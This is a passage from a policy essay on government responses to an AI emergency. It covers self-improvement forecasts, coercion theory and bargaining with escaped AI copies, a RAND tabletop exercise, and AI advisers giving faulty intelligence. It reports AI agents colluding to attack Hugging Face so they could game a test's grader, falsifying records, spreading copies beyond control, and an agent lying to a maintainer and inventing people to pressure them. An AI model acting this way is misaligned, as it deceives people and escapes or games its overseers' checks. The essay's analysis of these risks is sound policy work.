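The arithmetic also assumes a single AI system, but an emergency might involve several. If copies of the model were running on rented computers abroad, they would not improve when the company trained a successor. They would need their own computing power and time to do research. Meanwhile, the number of copies could grow within hours. Officials would face both the spread of copies outside the company, which would resemble past epidemics, and a changing model inside it, which would be unprecedented.

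### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Economists have tried to work out whether the condition for speeding up already holds. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure AI ability with an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Based on past data, they assume that raising the index by one point through better algorithms alone requires making the algorithms about 15% more efficient. So if a model that scores one point higher makes a company's research at least 15% more productive, each improvement is enough to produce the next, and progress accelerates without more people or chips. If the productivity gain is smaller, the loop still helps but cannot accelerate progress alone.

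Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate how much each index point adds to productivity. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. Over about the same period, Anthropic's engineers went from little measurable benefit to saying, in a survey, that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

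But 9% is an average. If each point had added 2% at the start of the period and the figure had risen steadily to 15% by the end, the average would be about the same, and the most recent models would be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. One sign is OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. They also expect growth spurts, in which AI speeds up one part of the work until the other parts hold it back. For instance, a component already running at half its maximum efficiency can only double its efficiency.

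The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might improve quickly at algorithms research, mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the results, while its other abilities improved slowly. That would affect the economy much less than a general explosion in AI capability, but it would be little comfort in an emergency, because breaking into computers also gives quick feedback on whether an attempt has worked.

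Officials looking for a warning sign may use the share of research that AI does, since companies publish it. Anthropic's figure was 26% in August 2026. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that more AI participation does not by itself show a lasting loop of improvement, because each improvement must also make the next one easier. Anthropic said in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

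The pace of progress can also be a misleading sign of whether AI self-improvement has begun to amplify itself. According to the mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), this can happen before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be rapid without it. When organizations share improvements, the field as a whole can become self-amplifying even though no single organization is, so a government that monitored each company separately could miss it.

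On this evidence, the third claimed difference did not yet hold in autumn 2026. Forecasters disagree about whether it will hold in a few years.

### What forecasters expect

The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI systems overtake the best human programmers, then the best AI researchers, and then people in general, within months of each other in 2027. The accompanying *Timelines Forecast* gave a substantial chance of superhuman programming by 2027.

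The same group's *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, December 2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model did. This is largely because the group now expects AI to provide less of a speed-up before coding is fully automated, a quantity close to the one Cunningham and colleagues found to be too small. The later date gives governments more time before a takeoff might begin, but it does not settle how fast one would be.

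In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate how much AI progress software improvements alone would produce in a year once AI systems had fully automated AI research. They give a probability of about 60% that more than three years of progress at recent rates would fit into less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would.

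If capability now doubles every 120 days, the forecast of three years of progress in one year means a doubling every 40 days on average, and ten years in one means a doubling about every 12 days. While a government spent thirteen days on a decision, capability would grow by about 25% in the first case and roughly double in the second. The second case, to which Davidson and Houlden give a one-in-five chance, would be very difficult for a slow government to handle, but it falls far short of the 90-fold growth in the table. These figures are averages, though, and growth could be much faster during part of the year.

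Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. They also quote one researcher's guess at what a millionfold gain in software might mean, though nobody knows whether software can improve that much. By that guess, a company that began with 30,000 AI researchers, each working at 30 times human speed, could end with 30 million, each much more capable and working at 120 times human speed.

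Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that asked about the growth of effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of software. Experts gave a median chance of 20% that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Both Clark and the survey's skeptics could be right, since a system might build its successor no faster than people do.

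### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reject the idea that AI is about to take off. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Their argument is mostly about what happens after someone invents a new method. Companies have to turn it into products, people have to change how they work, and in dangerous settings they adopt it slowly because mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because their developers could not let them learn by crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in research to grow gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins.

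AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive users of a technology set its pace, rather than the most cautious. Hospitals have been slow to buy AI prediction tools, but one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The users who matter most for a takeoff are the AI companies, and little stops them from putting a new model to work at once. The paper also argues that nobody has shown that AI must always need more data than people do to learn a skill, and points out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. It agrees that progress will have no sudden breaks, but says that smooth progress can still be very fast.

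The two sides differ less about an emergency than about the economy. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. The same is true of an AI system that has escaped. Slow adoption would protect jobs for a while, but it would not slow copies of that system running on rented computers. The remaining question is whether AI research will speed itself up. So far, the evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's gradual account better, though it does not rule out the other.

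Their later essay is mostly about what governments should do, and it answers the journalist Derek Thompson. In Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, he asks whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan report that he accepts their view of the labor market but thinks AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They judge how extraordinary an action is by three features:

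- It restricts people because of harm that the government expects but has not yet seen.
- It falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example by executive order.

The more of these features an action has, the stronger the case for it should be. By this standard, the June 2026 order against Fable 5 was very extraordinary. Most of the harm was still hypothetical, the order targeted a company over what other people might do with its model, and officials relied on export powers that Congress had not designed for this. An order to halt the model in the Friday scenario would be easier to defend. The company's own agents have already moved files that nobody told them to move, so the order would clearly have only one of these features, the use of emergency powers.

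Kapoor and Narayanan also warn about the burden of restricting AI. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though governments could control scarce uranium. They argue that because freely available AI models trail the best ones by only a few months, restrictions on AI companies can delay the spread of AI only briefly, and governments would have to keep tightening them. They recall that the American government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

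Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend the effort on resilience, such as helping hospitals, schools and power companies find and fix their security flaws. This is good advice for the years before an emergency, whether or not AI is a normal technology, because a hospital that has fixed its software is safer from both criminals and escaped AI agents. But nobody can do this work over a weekend, so a government that neglected it would be left with extraordinary measures, which Kapoor and Narayanan think tempt governments that are bad at ordinary policymaking.

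### What past crises can teach at each speed

Many lessons from past crises depend on the facts staying true while officials act on them. Whether a lesson that assumes a stable threat applies to an AI emergency depends on how fast AI capability is doubling. Federal testers took 18 days to approve a fix for Fable 5. If capability was doubling every 120 days, the best models would have improved by about 11% in that time, and the work was worth doing. If it had been doubling every seven days, they would have improved sixfold, and the testers would have approved a fix for a model that mattered much less than its successors.

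If takeoff is slow, most of the record of past crises applies again. Officials could wait for better evidence, bring in outside experts and ask Congress for a missing power, as they have in other emergencies, and the AI would change little in the meantime. They would still have to ask whether copies of it were spreading, and they would still depend on a private company for much of their information, but neither problem results from how fast capability grows.

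If takeoff is fast, the flash crash is a better guide than 1962. The exchange's rule worked because it specified a condition and an action, so nobody had to understand the crash first. Chan and colleagues suggest similar measures for AI, including limits on how much capability may rise within a given period and ways to pause particular research inside data centers. Ord suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times. With both kinds of measures in place, a government could decide in advance what should happen if generation times fell below some level. The rule should refer to the rate of change or to the behavior of a company's systems, because a rule that named a particular model would soon be out of date.

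A halt can also restore the slower pace of change that gave officials time to decide in past crises. Officials cannot turn an AI adversary into a state or create a precedent by giving an order, but if a company stops training its next model, the facts about its models stop changing. The halt would not bind a foreign rival or affect copies already outside the company. The company could still use its present model to look for those copies, if officials were willing to trust the model to do so. On the Friday call, a pause in work on the successor would be worth asking for first, because what officials learned about the company's models on Saturday would still be true on Monday.

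## When the adversary may be a system rather than a state

After a halt in training, officials on the Friday call would still have to deal with any copies of the model running abroad. They could try to find and switch off every copy, or use threats or offers to get the copies to stop, which is how governments have ended some of their most dangerous confrontations with each other. The fourth claimed difference is that, with an AI system, officials might have nobody to threaten or bargain with.

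### What a threat needs

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, separates brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or blocks something directly and needs only enough strength. Coercion gets an opponent to give way by threatening harm he can still avoid. Force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, but a threat works only on someone who can suffer or has something to lose. A driver who pushes into an intersection is counting on the other driver to value his car and his limbs, and Schelling notes that the tactic fails against a vehicle with nobody in it.

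Coercion also requires the side making the threat to know what its opponent values and fears. The opponent must understand the demand and believe that complying will prevent the harm. The two sides' interests also cannot be completely opposed, or no outcome would suit both better than a fight.

In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter, Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which keeps an opponent from starting something, from compellence, which makes an opponent act. Deterrence is easier because a government can set up a tripwire and wait. To compel, it usually has to start inflicting harm and continue until the opponent acts, so it must choose a harm that it can itself tolerate for that long, such as a blockade. On the Friday call, it would be too late for deterrence because the agents would have already moved the files.

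Threats and promises also have to be hard to abandon. A country that breaks one commitment makes people doubt its others, and Schelling thinks this consequence is what gives commitments their value. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), describe three ways to make a commitment credible: giving up some freedom to act, changing what one would gain or lose later, and deliberately running a shared risk.

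Finally, a threat has to reach someone who can comply. Kennedy aimed his television address of 22 October 1962 at the Soviet Union and deliberately expressed concern for the Cubans. Schelling infers that Kennedy had decided to treat the missiles as a dispute with Moscow. The Soviets replied the next day, complaining mostly about America's treatment of Cuba. Kennedy's choice made sense, because Khrushchev could order the missiles out.

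Bargaining in 1962 therefore rested on five things: someone to address, interests each side could understand, something to lose, promises that would hold, and a single actor who could stop. Whether an escaped AI agent would supply any of these was mostly speculation until two incidents in July 2026 provided some evidence.

### What the agents did in July 2026

The first was the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by three investigators, one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

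The test's developers had accidentally made many of the agents' tasks impossible. Those agents looked for a way to fool the program that would score their work. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, and less to steal answers. The agents believed the program would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, but as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents already had a way to cheat that would have worked without such a check, so the attack grew out of their mistake about how OpenAI would grade the test.

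OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could study and could remove confidential details from their report. Some of the agents' activity was missing from the data, and there was so much of the rest that the investigators relied heavily on AI they called "often-unreliable" to read it. OpenAI did not pay them, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

The second incident happened at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a few weeks after the first. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven different models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unrequested actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the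 project's volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, shut everything down within an hour, and found no evidence of real harm.

### Could officials bargain with an escaped agent?

Officials could at least talk to an AI agent, since it can read and write. The agent at AISI communicated fluently with strangers. It also lied to them, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. In the Friday scenario nobody would know where to send a message, because nobody would know which machines held running copies. A copy that did receive a message might take it for part of a test, and would then have little reason to fear a president's threats. AISI still cannot say when its agent understood it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed the whole situation was fictional.

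An agent that did not answer messages might still respond to actions. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) uses "bargaining" to include the tacit kind, in which opponents watch and interpret each other's moves. Officials could cut off one data center and see whether copies of the agent elsewhere changed their behavior. But if the copies went quiet, officials would not know whether the copies had given in or were hiding.

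An AI agent's interests are in one respect easier to discern than a foreign leader's. The investigators at OpenAI had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and the CIA had nothing like that for Khrushchev. Greenblatt's summary (2026) says the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn about the scoring program, and that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But the investigators could learn this only because OpenAI had kept the records, and some agents had tried to falsify them. About 7% of the records contained small falsifications, apparently tests. Officials would be unlikely to have any such records for a copy of an agent on a foreign machine.

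Whether an agent has anything to lose depends on what it is trying to achieve. A single agent that wants to finish a task can't do so once it is switched off, so the threat of a shutdown might influence it. The threat is much weaker when there are many copies, because the others can carry on. During the July incident, some agents deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the rest, giving up their chance of passing the test.

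Suppose officials threaten to delete every copy they find, and they have a 95% chance of finding each one. If there are ten copies, the chance of finding them all is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If there are a hundred, it is about 0.6%. Copies that cared only about their shared goal would therefore have little to fear from the threat. (The sum assumes that officials find or miss each copy separately. A single scan that recognized the model's files might find all of them or none.)

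Threatening to delete the original model could also be pointless because the company in the Friday scenario says the model is its best tool for finding the copies. Schelling describes the same difficulty in a film where a pirate holds a knife to the throat of a captive who knows where the money is. The captive knows that the pirates can't learn the location from him if they kill him.

Promises would be hard for either side to keep. Officials might offer to leave one copy of an escaped AI running if it revealed where the others were. Breaking a promise to an ally damages a government's relations with its other allies, but breaking this one would probably please voters, and a capable AI could predict that. The AI's own promise might not last either. If a copy agreed to something on Saturday and had trained a different successor by Tuesday, the successor might not honor the agreement.

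The Hugging Face attack also gives some idea of whether one agent could stop the others. An agent that called itself PHASEONE, followed by a number, organized much of the work. The investigators estimate that it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. It had a good deal of influence, but nothing suggests that the others would have stopped on its orders. At least one agent refused to take part because it thought the plan looked malicious, according to the copy of the report on LessWrong. The attack wound down without any negotiation after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July.

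In 1962, Kennedy threatened his opponent, left him a way out, and made a deal. Most of the conditions that supported this approach are missing or doubtful when the adversary is an escaped agent with many copies, so officials should not count on it.

### Epidemics, worms and terrorists

Governments have also fought opponents that they could not bargain with. Two questions help to sort them.

| Opponent | Does it plan against you? | Can you talk to it? |
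|---|---|---|
| A state | Yes | Yes, and its leaders can usually make it stop |
| A terrorist group | Yes | Sometimes, often through others |
| A virus | No | No |
| A computer worm | No, though its author may | No, though police may find its author |
| An escaped AI agent | Possibly | Yes, if you can reach it, but its answers may be false and may not bind other copies |

The methods that work on viruses and worms are forms of brute force in Schelling's sense. Health officials isolate patients and trace contacts, and network administrators disconnect machines. These methods need no cooperation from the virus or the worm, so they would still be useful against an AI that refused to talk.

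Lessons from pandemics would be less reliable against an AI that could plan. In March 2020 Boris Johnson could announce on television exactly what would close and when, because the virus could not act on the information. An AI with internet access could read that cloud companies were going to search their machines on Sunday night and move before then. The pandemic lesson that governments should tell the public early and in detail would still apply to the existence of an emergency, but governments might need to keep the details of a search secret.

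A terrorist group is the closest match of the four, since it plans and is hard to bargain with. After 11 September 2001 President Bush demanded that the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, hand over al-Qaeda's leaders, and attacked when they refused. He did not try to persuade al-Qaeda itself to stop. An escaped AI would also have hosts, namely the companies whose machines it ran on and the governments of the countries where those machines were. These hosts could be found and would have something to lose, so coercion could work on them even if it did not work on the AI. A cloud company could also switch off a machine much more easily than the Taliban could have handed over Osama bin Laden.

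### The Robot Insurgency exercise

All of this assumes that officials know they are dealing with an AI. RAND tested what might happen if they did not. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a tabletop exercise that RAND held over two months beginning in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

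The exercise had two turns, set 12 to 18 months in the future. In the first, a huge cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people were dead in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible, and the players had to advise the president on how to respond. In the second turn, a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and had begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and their goals were unknown.

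Smith and colleagues found that the players' advice depended most on who or what they thought had caused the attack. Each of the main suspects required a different response, and two of those responses each needed help from a country that the other would treat as an enemy.

| Suspected attacker | What players thought the response would need |
|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war, and moving to head off Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait |
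| Terrorists | A broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

The United States could hardly rush forces toward Taiwan while asking Beijing to help it shut down infected networks. Players in all four runs wanted the government to get better at tracing AI attacks quickly. They also looked for what they called no-regret measures, which would be right whoever was responsible:

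- strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications
- isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised
- planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

Even "no-regret" measures can do harm, because hospitals and banks also use data centers. The players worried that they could not predict the economic effects of emergency measures. In every run, they doubted that the government could shut down the affected systems on a wide scale or knew which ones to shut down first.

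In the second turn, the players mostly turned to force. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. But they also wanted experts who could analyze the agent's motives and work out how to communicate with it, as if they hoped to bargain. They wanted a channel to Beijing set up in advance for this kind of emergency. Players in one run pointed out that the agent might have compromised the world's telephone and data networks, so officials would need another way to talk to each other. Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public, and neither could agree on whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

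The exercise does not show how likely such an attack is, because RAND scripted the attack to be the work of a rogue AI. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and in the third run nine of the twelve were junior analysts. But the conflict between the responses does not depend much on who was playing, because anyone who tried to mobilize against China and work with it at the same time would have faced the same conflict.

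### How sure do officials need to be?

The conflict between responses can be written as a simple calculation. Suppose there are only two suspects, China and a rogue AI, and that *p* is the probability that China did it. Let *M* be the harm from mobilizing against China when it is innocent, and *C* the harm from cooperating with China when it is guilty. Mobilizing has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *M*, and cooperating has one of *p* × *C*. Mobilizing is the better choice only if

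*p* > *M*/(*M* + *C*)

Mistaken mobilization might start a war with a country whose help was essential. If that made it four times as harmful as mistaken cooperation, officials should mobilize only if they are more than 80% sure that China was responsible. If they put the chance at 50%, cooperating is better, with an expected harm of 0.5*C* against 2*C* for mobilizing, where *C* is the harm of mistaken cooperation. Waiting for a definite answer would be better still if the delay did less harm than 0.5*C*. No-regret measures help by reducing the harm done while officials wait.

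The RAND players received a definite answer after a week, but real officials might not. OpenAI took a week to discover the Hugging Face attack and nearly eight weeks to record the Medicare breach. Finding out why agents acted as they did takes longer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks outside investigators need to do this, including access to run the models themselves, complete records, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. Officials first responding to an attack could manage without most of this, but they would need to know whose agent it was and whether anybody had ordered the attack.

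A state might lie about the second question. Schelling describes how countries test each other's commitments with small trespasses and, if they meet resistance, pretend the trespass was accidental or unauthorized. A government that used an AI agent for an attack could similarly claim that the agent had escaped. In the Friday scenario, Washington might have to tell Beijing the same thing truthfully, and Beijing would have no easy way to check. A warning sent before Beijing noticed anything would be more believable than an explanation afterward.

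### Owners and the word "rogue"

Some people object to treating an AI system as the adversary. They say an AI agent is a product that a company built, set a task and ran, and that calling it "rogue" shifts blame from the company to a machine. The two incidents of July 2026 largely support this objection. OpenAI and AISI controlled the machines the agents ran on. AISI acknowledges that it left the internet open, switched off the models' hacking filters and did not monitor the exercise live. Some of the agents' instructions wrongly implied that they could not succeed within the rules, and none told them not to deceive people. One commenter under the LessWrong copy of the OpenAI investigation argued that the law should force AI companies to accept independent investigators after serious incidents, with access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board after a plane crash.

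Holding owners responsible also restores most of what Schelling says a threat needs. A company has an address and money to lose, its managers can go to prison, and it can make credible promises because courts will enforce them. The objection is therefore a good guide to preventing an emergency, since governments can deter careless companies even if they can't deter the AI. It helps much less in ending one, because punishment does not bring back an escaped agent. An American court convicted Robert Morris for the worm he released in 1988, but the conviction did nothing to clean up the infected machines. If copies of a model were running abroad, its owner could not simply order them to stop, and if thieves had taken the model, officials might not know at first who was running it.

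A related objection is that a person using AI is a likelier attacker than AI acting alone. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article mostly about AI that acts on its own goals, agrees that misuse by people is a serious and separate danger. Many criminals, terrorists and governments already want to do this kind of damage, and AI could let them do it without recruiting experts. Officials should therefore suspect people first, but they should also consider that AI may be acting alone, since 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face without being told to. However, both incidents in July happened during hacking tests under unusual conditions, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere. One of the investigators at OpenAI still calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

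### Proposals to bargain with AI

Salib, who teaches law, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think that people could bargain with advanced AI if the law gave both sides a reason to. They argue that current law pushes the two sides toward conflict. An AI system is a company's property, and the company will want to replace it if their goals differ even partly. A system that shares 80% of the company's goals, for example, is worth more to it than one that shares 40%. The AI can expect to be replaced, so it has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side has an incentive to attack.

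Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. People might, for example, pay an AI in computing power for a cure for a disease. No contract could enforce a promise not to destroy each other, because the destroyed party could not sue. But many small deals would make peace more valuable than a fight, and an AI with property would have something to lose. Threatening the AI with legal punishment would add little, Salib and Goldstein say, because it already expects to be switched off. A right not to be switched off would not solve the problem either, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI became more powerful.

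Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do, and that if only one attacks, it gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Now suppose that peace also allows trade. Each round is worth 0.5 to each side, and after every round another follows with probability *d*, so the expected value of the trade is 0.5/(1 − *d*). If *d* is 0.9, trade is worth 5 and peace is worth 3 + 5 = 8 to each side, so neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner.

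Peace is better than attacking only if *d* is above 0.75. An AI that expected to stop needing people within weeks would put *d* much lower, so a fast takeoff would undermine the deal. Salib and Goldstein think trade could last longer than many people expect. Even an AI that was better than people at everything might find its own time so valuable that it would do better to leave some work to them. Trade also does not remove the risk of a fight. In the example, a side that expects an attack still gets 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking, so each side has to trust that the other wants peace.

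The proposal assumes an AI that pursues lasting goals, thinks strategically and wants things that people can provide. It also assumes that courts can tell who has signed a contract. A corporation's officers sign for it, but it is unclear who would sign for a thousand copies of a model, or whether the other copies would owe one copy's debts. Salib and Goldstein accept that conflict could still break out in many ways.

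They propose enacting laws before a crisis. Officials on the Friday call would have no such laws, no history of trade with the model and no reason to expect a copy to trust them. The officials would also have trouble finding anything to offer, because the obvious thing to offer is computing power, which the copies could use to spread.

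## When the advisers may themselves be AI

Officials who cannot bargain with an escaped AI system still have to find out what it is doing, and they would probably use other AI systems to do so. On the Friday call, the company says its best tool for finding the copies is the model itself. The fifth claimed difference is that officials might be unable to tell whether advice from an AI system is sound.

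### How leaders check human advisers

In the spring of 2011, President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send commandos to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where the CIA thought Osama bin Laden might be living. One of the CIA's leading analysts on the case put the chance that he was there at 95%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60%, and a reviewer who had taken a fresh look at the evidence put it at 40%. When Obama asked why they differed so much, Morell said they all had the same information, but he was more cautious because he had lived through the agency's wrong conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

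Obama could ask because his advisers had given him separate estimates, and he learned from the answer how much of their disagreement came from their careers. Leaders can also dismiss an adviser who misleads them. These checks don't remove conflicts of interest. Paulson ran the investment bank Goldman Sachs until 2006, and critics suspected old loyalties when he let Lehman fail and helped other firms. But everyone knew where he had worked, and Congress could question him.

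HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarizes an essay in which a hypothetical AI system combines the Abbottabad estimates into a single figure of 63.7%. A president who saw only that number would not know to ask why one estimate was 95% and another 40%.

Questioning an AI adviser is easy but less informative than questioning a person. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. They explained their wrong answers at length but almost never mentioned the pattern. Morell's explanation might have been incomplete too, but Obama could compare it with what he knew of Morell's past.

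### Warning computers, 1979 to 1984

Governments have relied on machine advice about nuclear war for decades, and some of it has been badly wrong. NORAD, the North American air defense command, had a false alarm in November 1979 and another early on 3 June 1980. In the second, screens at the American bomber command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and seconds later many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But as in 1979, satellites and radars showed no missiles, and the numbers on the screens kept changing in ways that made no sense. The fault came back three days later, and engineers traced it to a failed computer chip worth less than a dollar. NORAD's equipment constantly sent out test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip had put 2s in place of some of the zeros.

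On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Its computer rated the warning highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow, could not wait for ground radars to confirm it, so he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and as an engineer who had worked on the system, he knew it had flaws. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had in fact triggered the warning. Petrov later said that he had been only about half sure, and that colleagues with purely military training would probably have reported an attack.

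The closest of these cases to AI policy advice is a computer model that the KGB used alongside RYAN, its program for detecting preparations for an American first strike. According to an American intelligence review written in 1990 and declassified in 2015, the model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and calculated a Soviet score from about 40,000 weighted military, economic and political factors. The KGB thought that the Soviet Union was safe at 60 and in serious danger at 40. By 1984 the score was reportedly 45. Moscow also told KGB officers abroad to look for signs of war, such as lights on late at the British defense ministry. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that because Moscow had asked for alarming reports, his colleagues sent ones they did not believe.

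NORAD's officers could check radar for missiles, but no instrument measures whether a rival intends to attack. The KGB's model therefore mostly turned Soviet leaders' fears into a number. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo worries that AI will do the same for presidents, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis".

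### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (The Intercept, 28 September 2026), Sam Biddle wrote that a language model had almost misled the American military into a war with China. He credited the story to CNN, which had published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) ten days earlier.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the fullest retelling of CNN's account. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard intelligence report format, then circulated it. Armed personnel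 were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely at the evidence and called off the operation.

Other outlets repeated the story without adding sources. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, attributes it to CNN's four anonymous sources, and *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) also relies on CNN. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) described the incident as fact in a letter to President Trump, based on press reports. US Central Command did not immediately respond to AFP, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), a Slashdot summary of an essay by two critics of the AI industry, fairly describes the incident as "as-yet independently unverified".

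Four people told CNN that this happened, and in these accounts the military had neither confirmed nor denied it. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. We can only guess whether China would have fought over a boarded ship, and Biddle's suggestion that the incident could have led to human extinction is much more speculative.

If the account is accurate, the second use of AI probably mattered as much as the first. The officials who received the report could not tell that its central claim came from a chatbot, because the report looked like those they normally trusted. CNN's sources also warned that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in intelligence work, that analysts felt pressure to produce reports faster, and that no single set of rules governed their use of AI, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear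 warning almost triggered US-China war*. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the department's own AI platform in its first five months.

### Advice that argues

The warning systems of 1979 to 1983 could report missiles, but a chatbot can also defend its report and propose a response. At least one president has reportedly asked a chatbot about a military operation. TIME reported in October 2026 that Trump had spent hours questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, at a White House meeting with Musk the previous December. According to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026), Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official at the meeting said Grok's answer was that many would probably celebrate. American forces captured Maduro weeks later, and many Venezuelans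 celebrated.

The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) says there is no evidence that Grok determined the operation. Trump reportedly thought Grok was "ingenious", but many people could have predicted that an unpopular leader's fall would please his opponents. A leader who is impressed by one easy answer may trust the next one too much. Grok's owner was also in the room. If a human adviser's employer had sat in on one of Obama's meetings, Obama would probably have noticed the possible conflict of interest.

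AI can also be very persuasive. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. A cabinet official with staff to check claims should be harder to persuade than a potential donor, though perhaps not late at night, when the official is tired and fewer staff are available.

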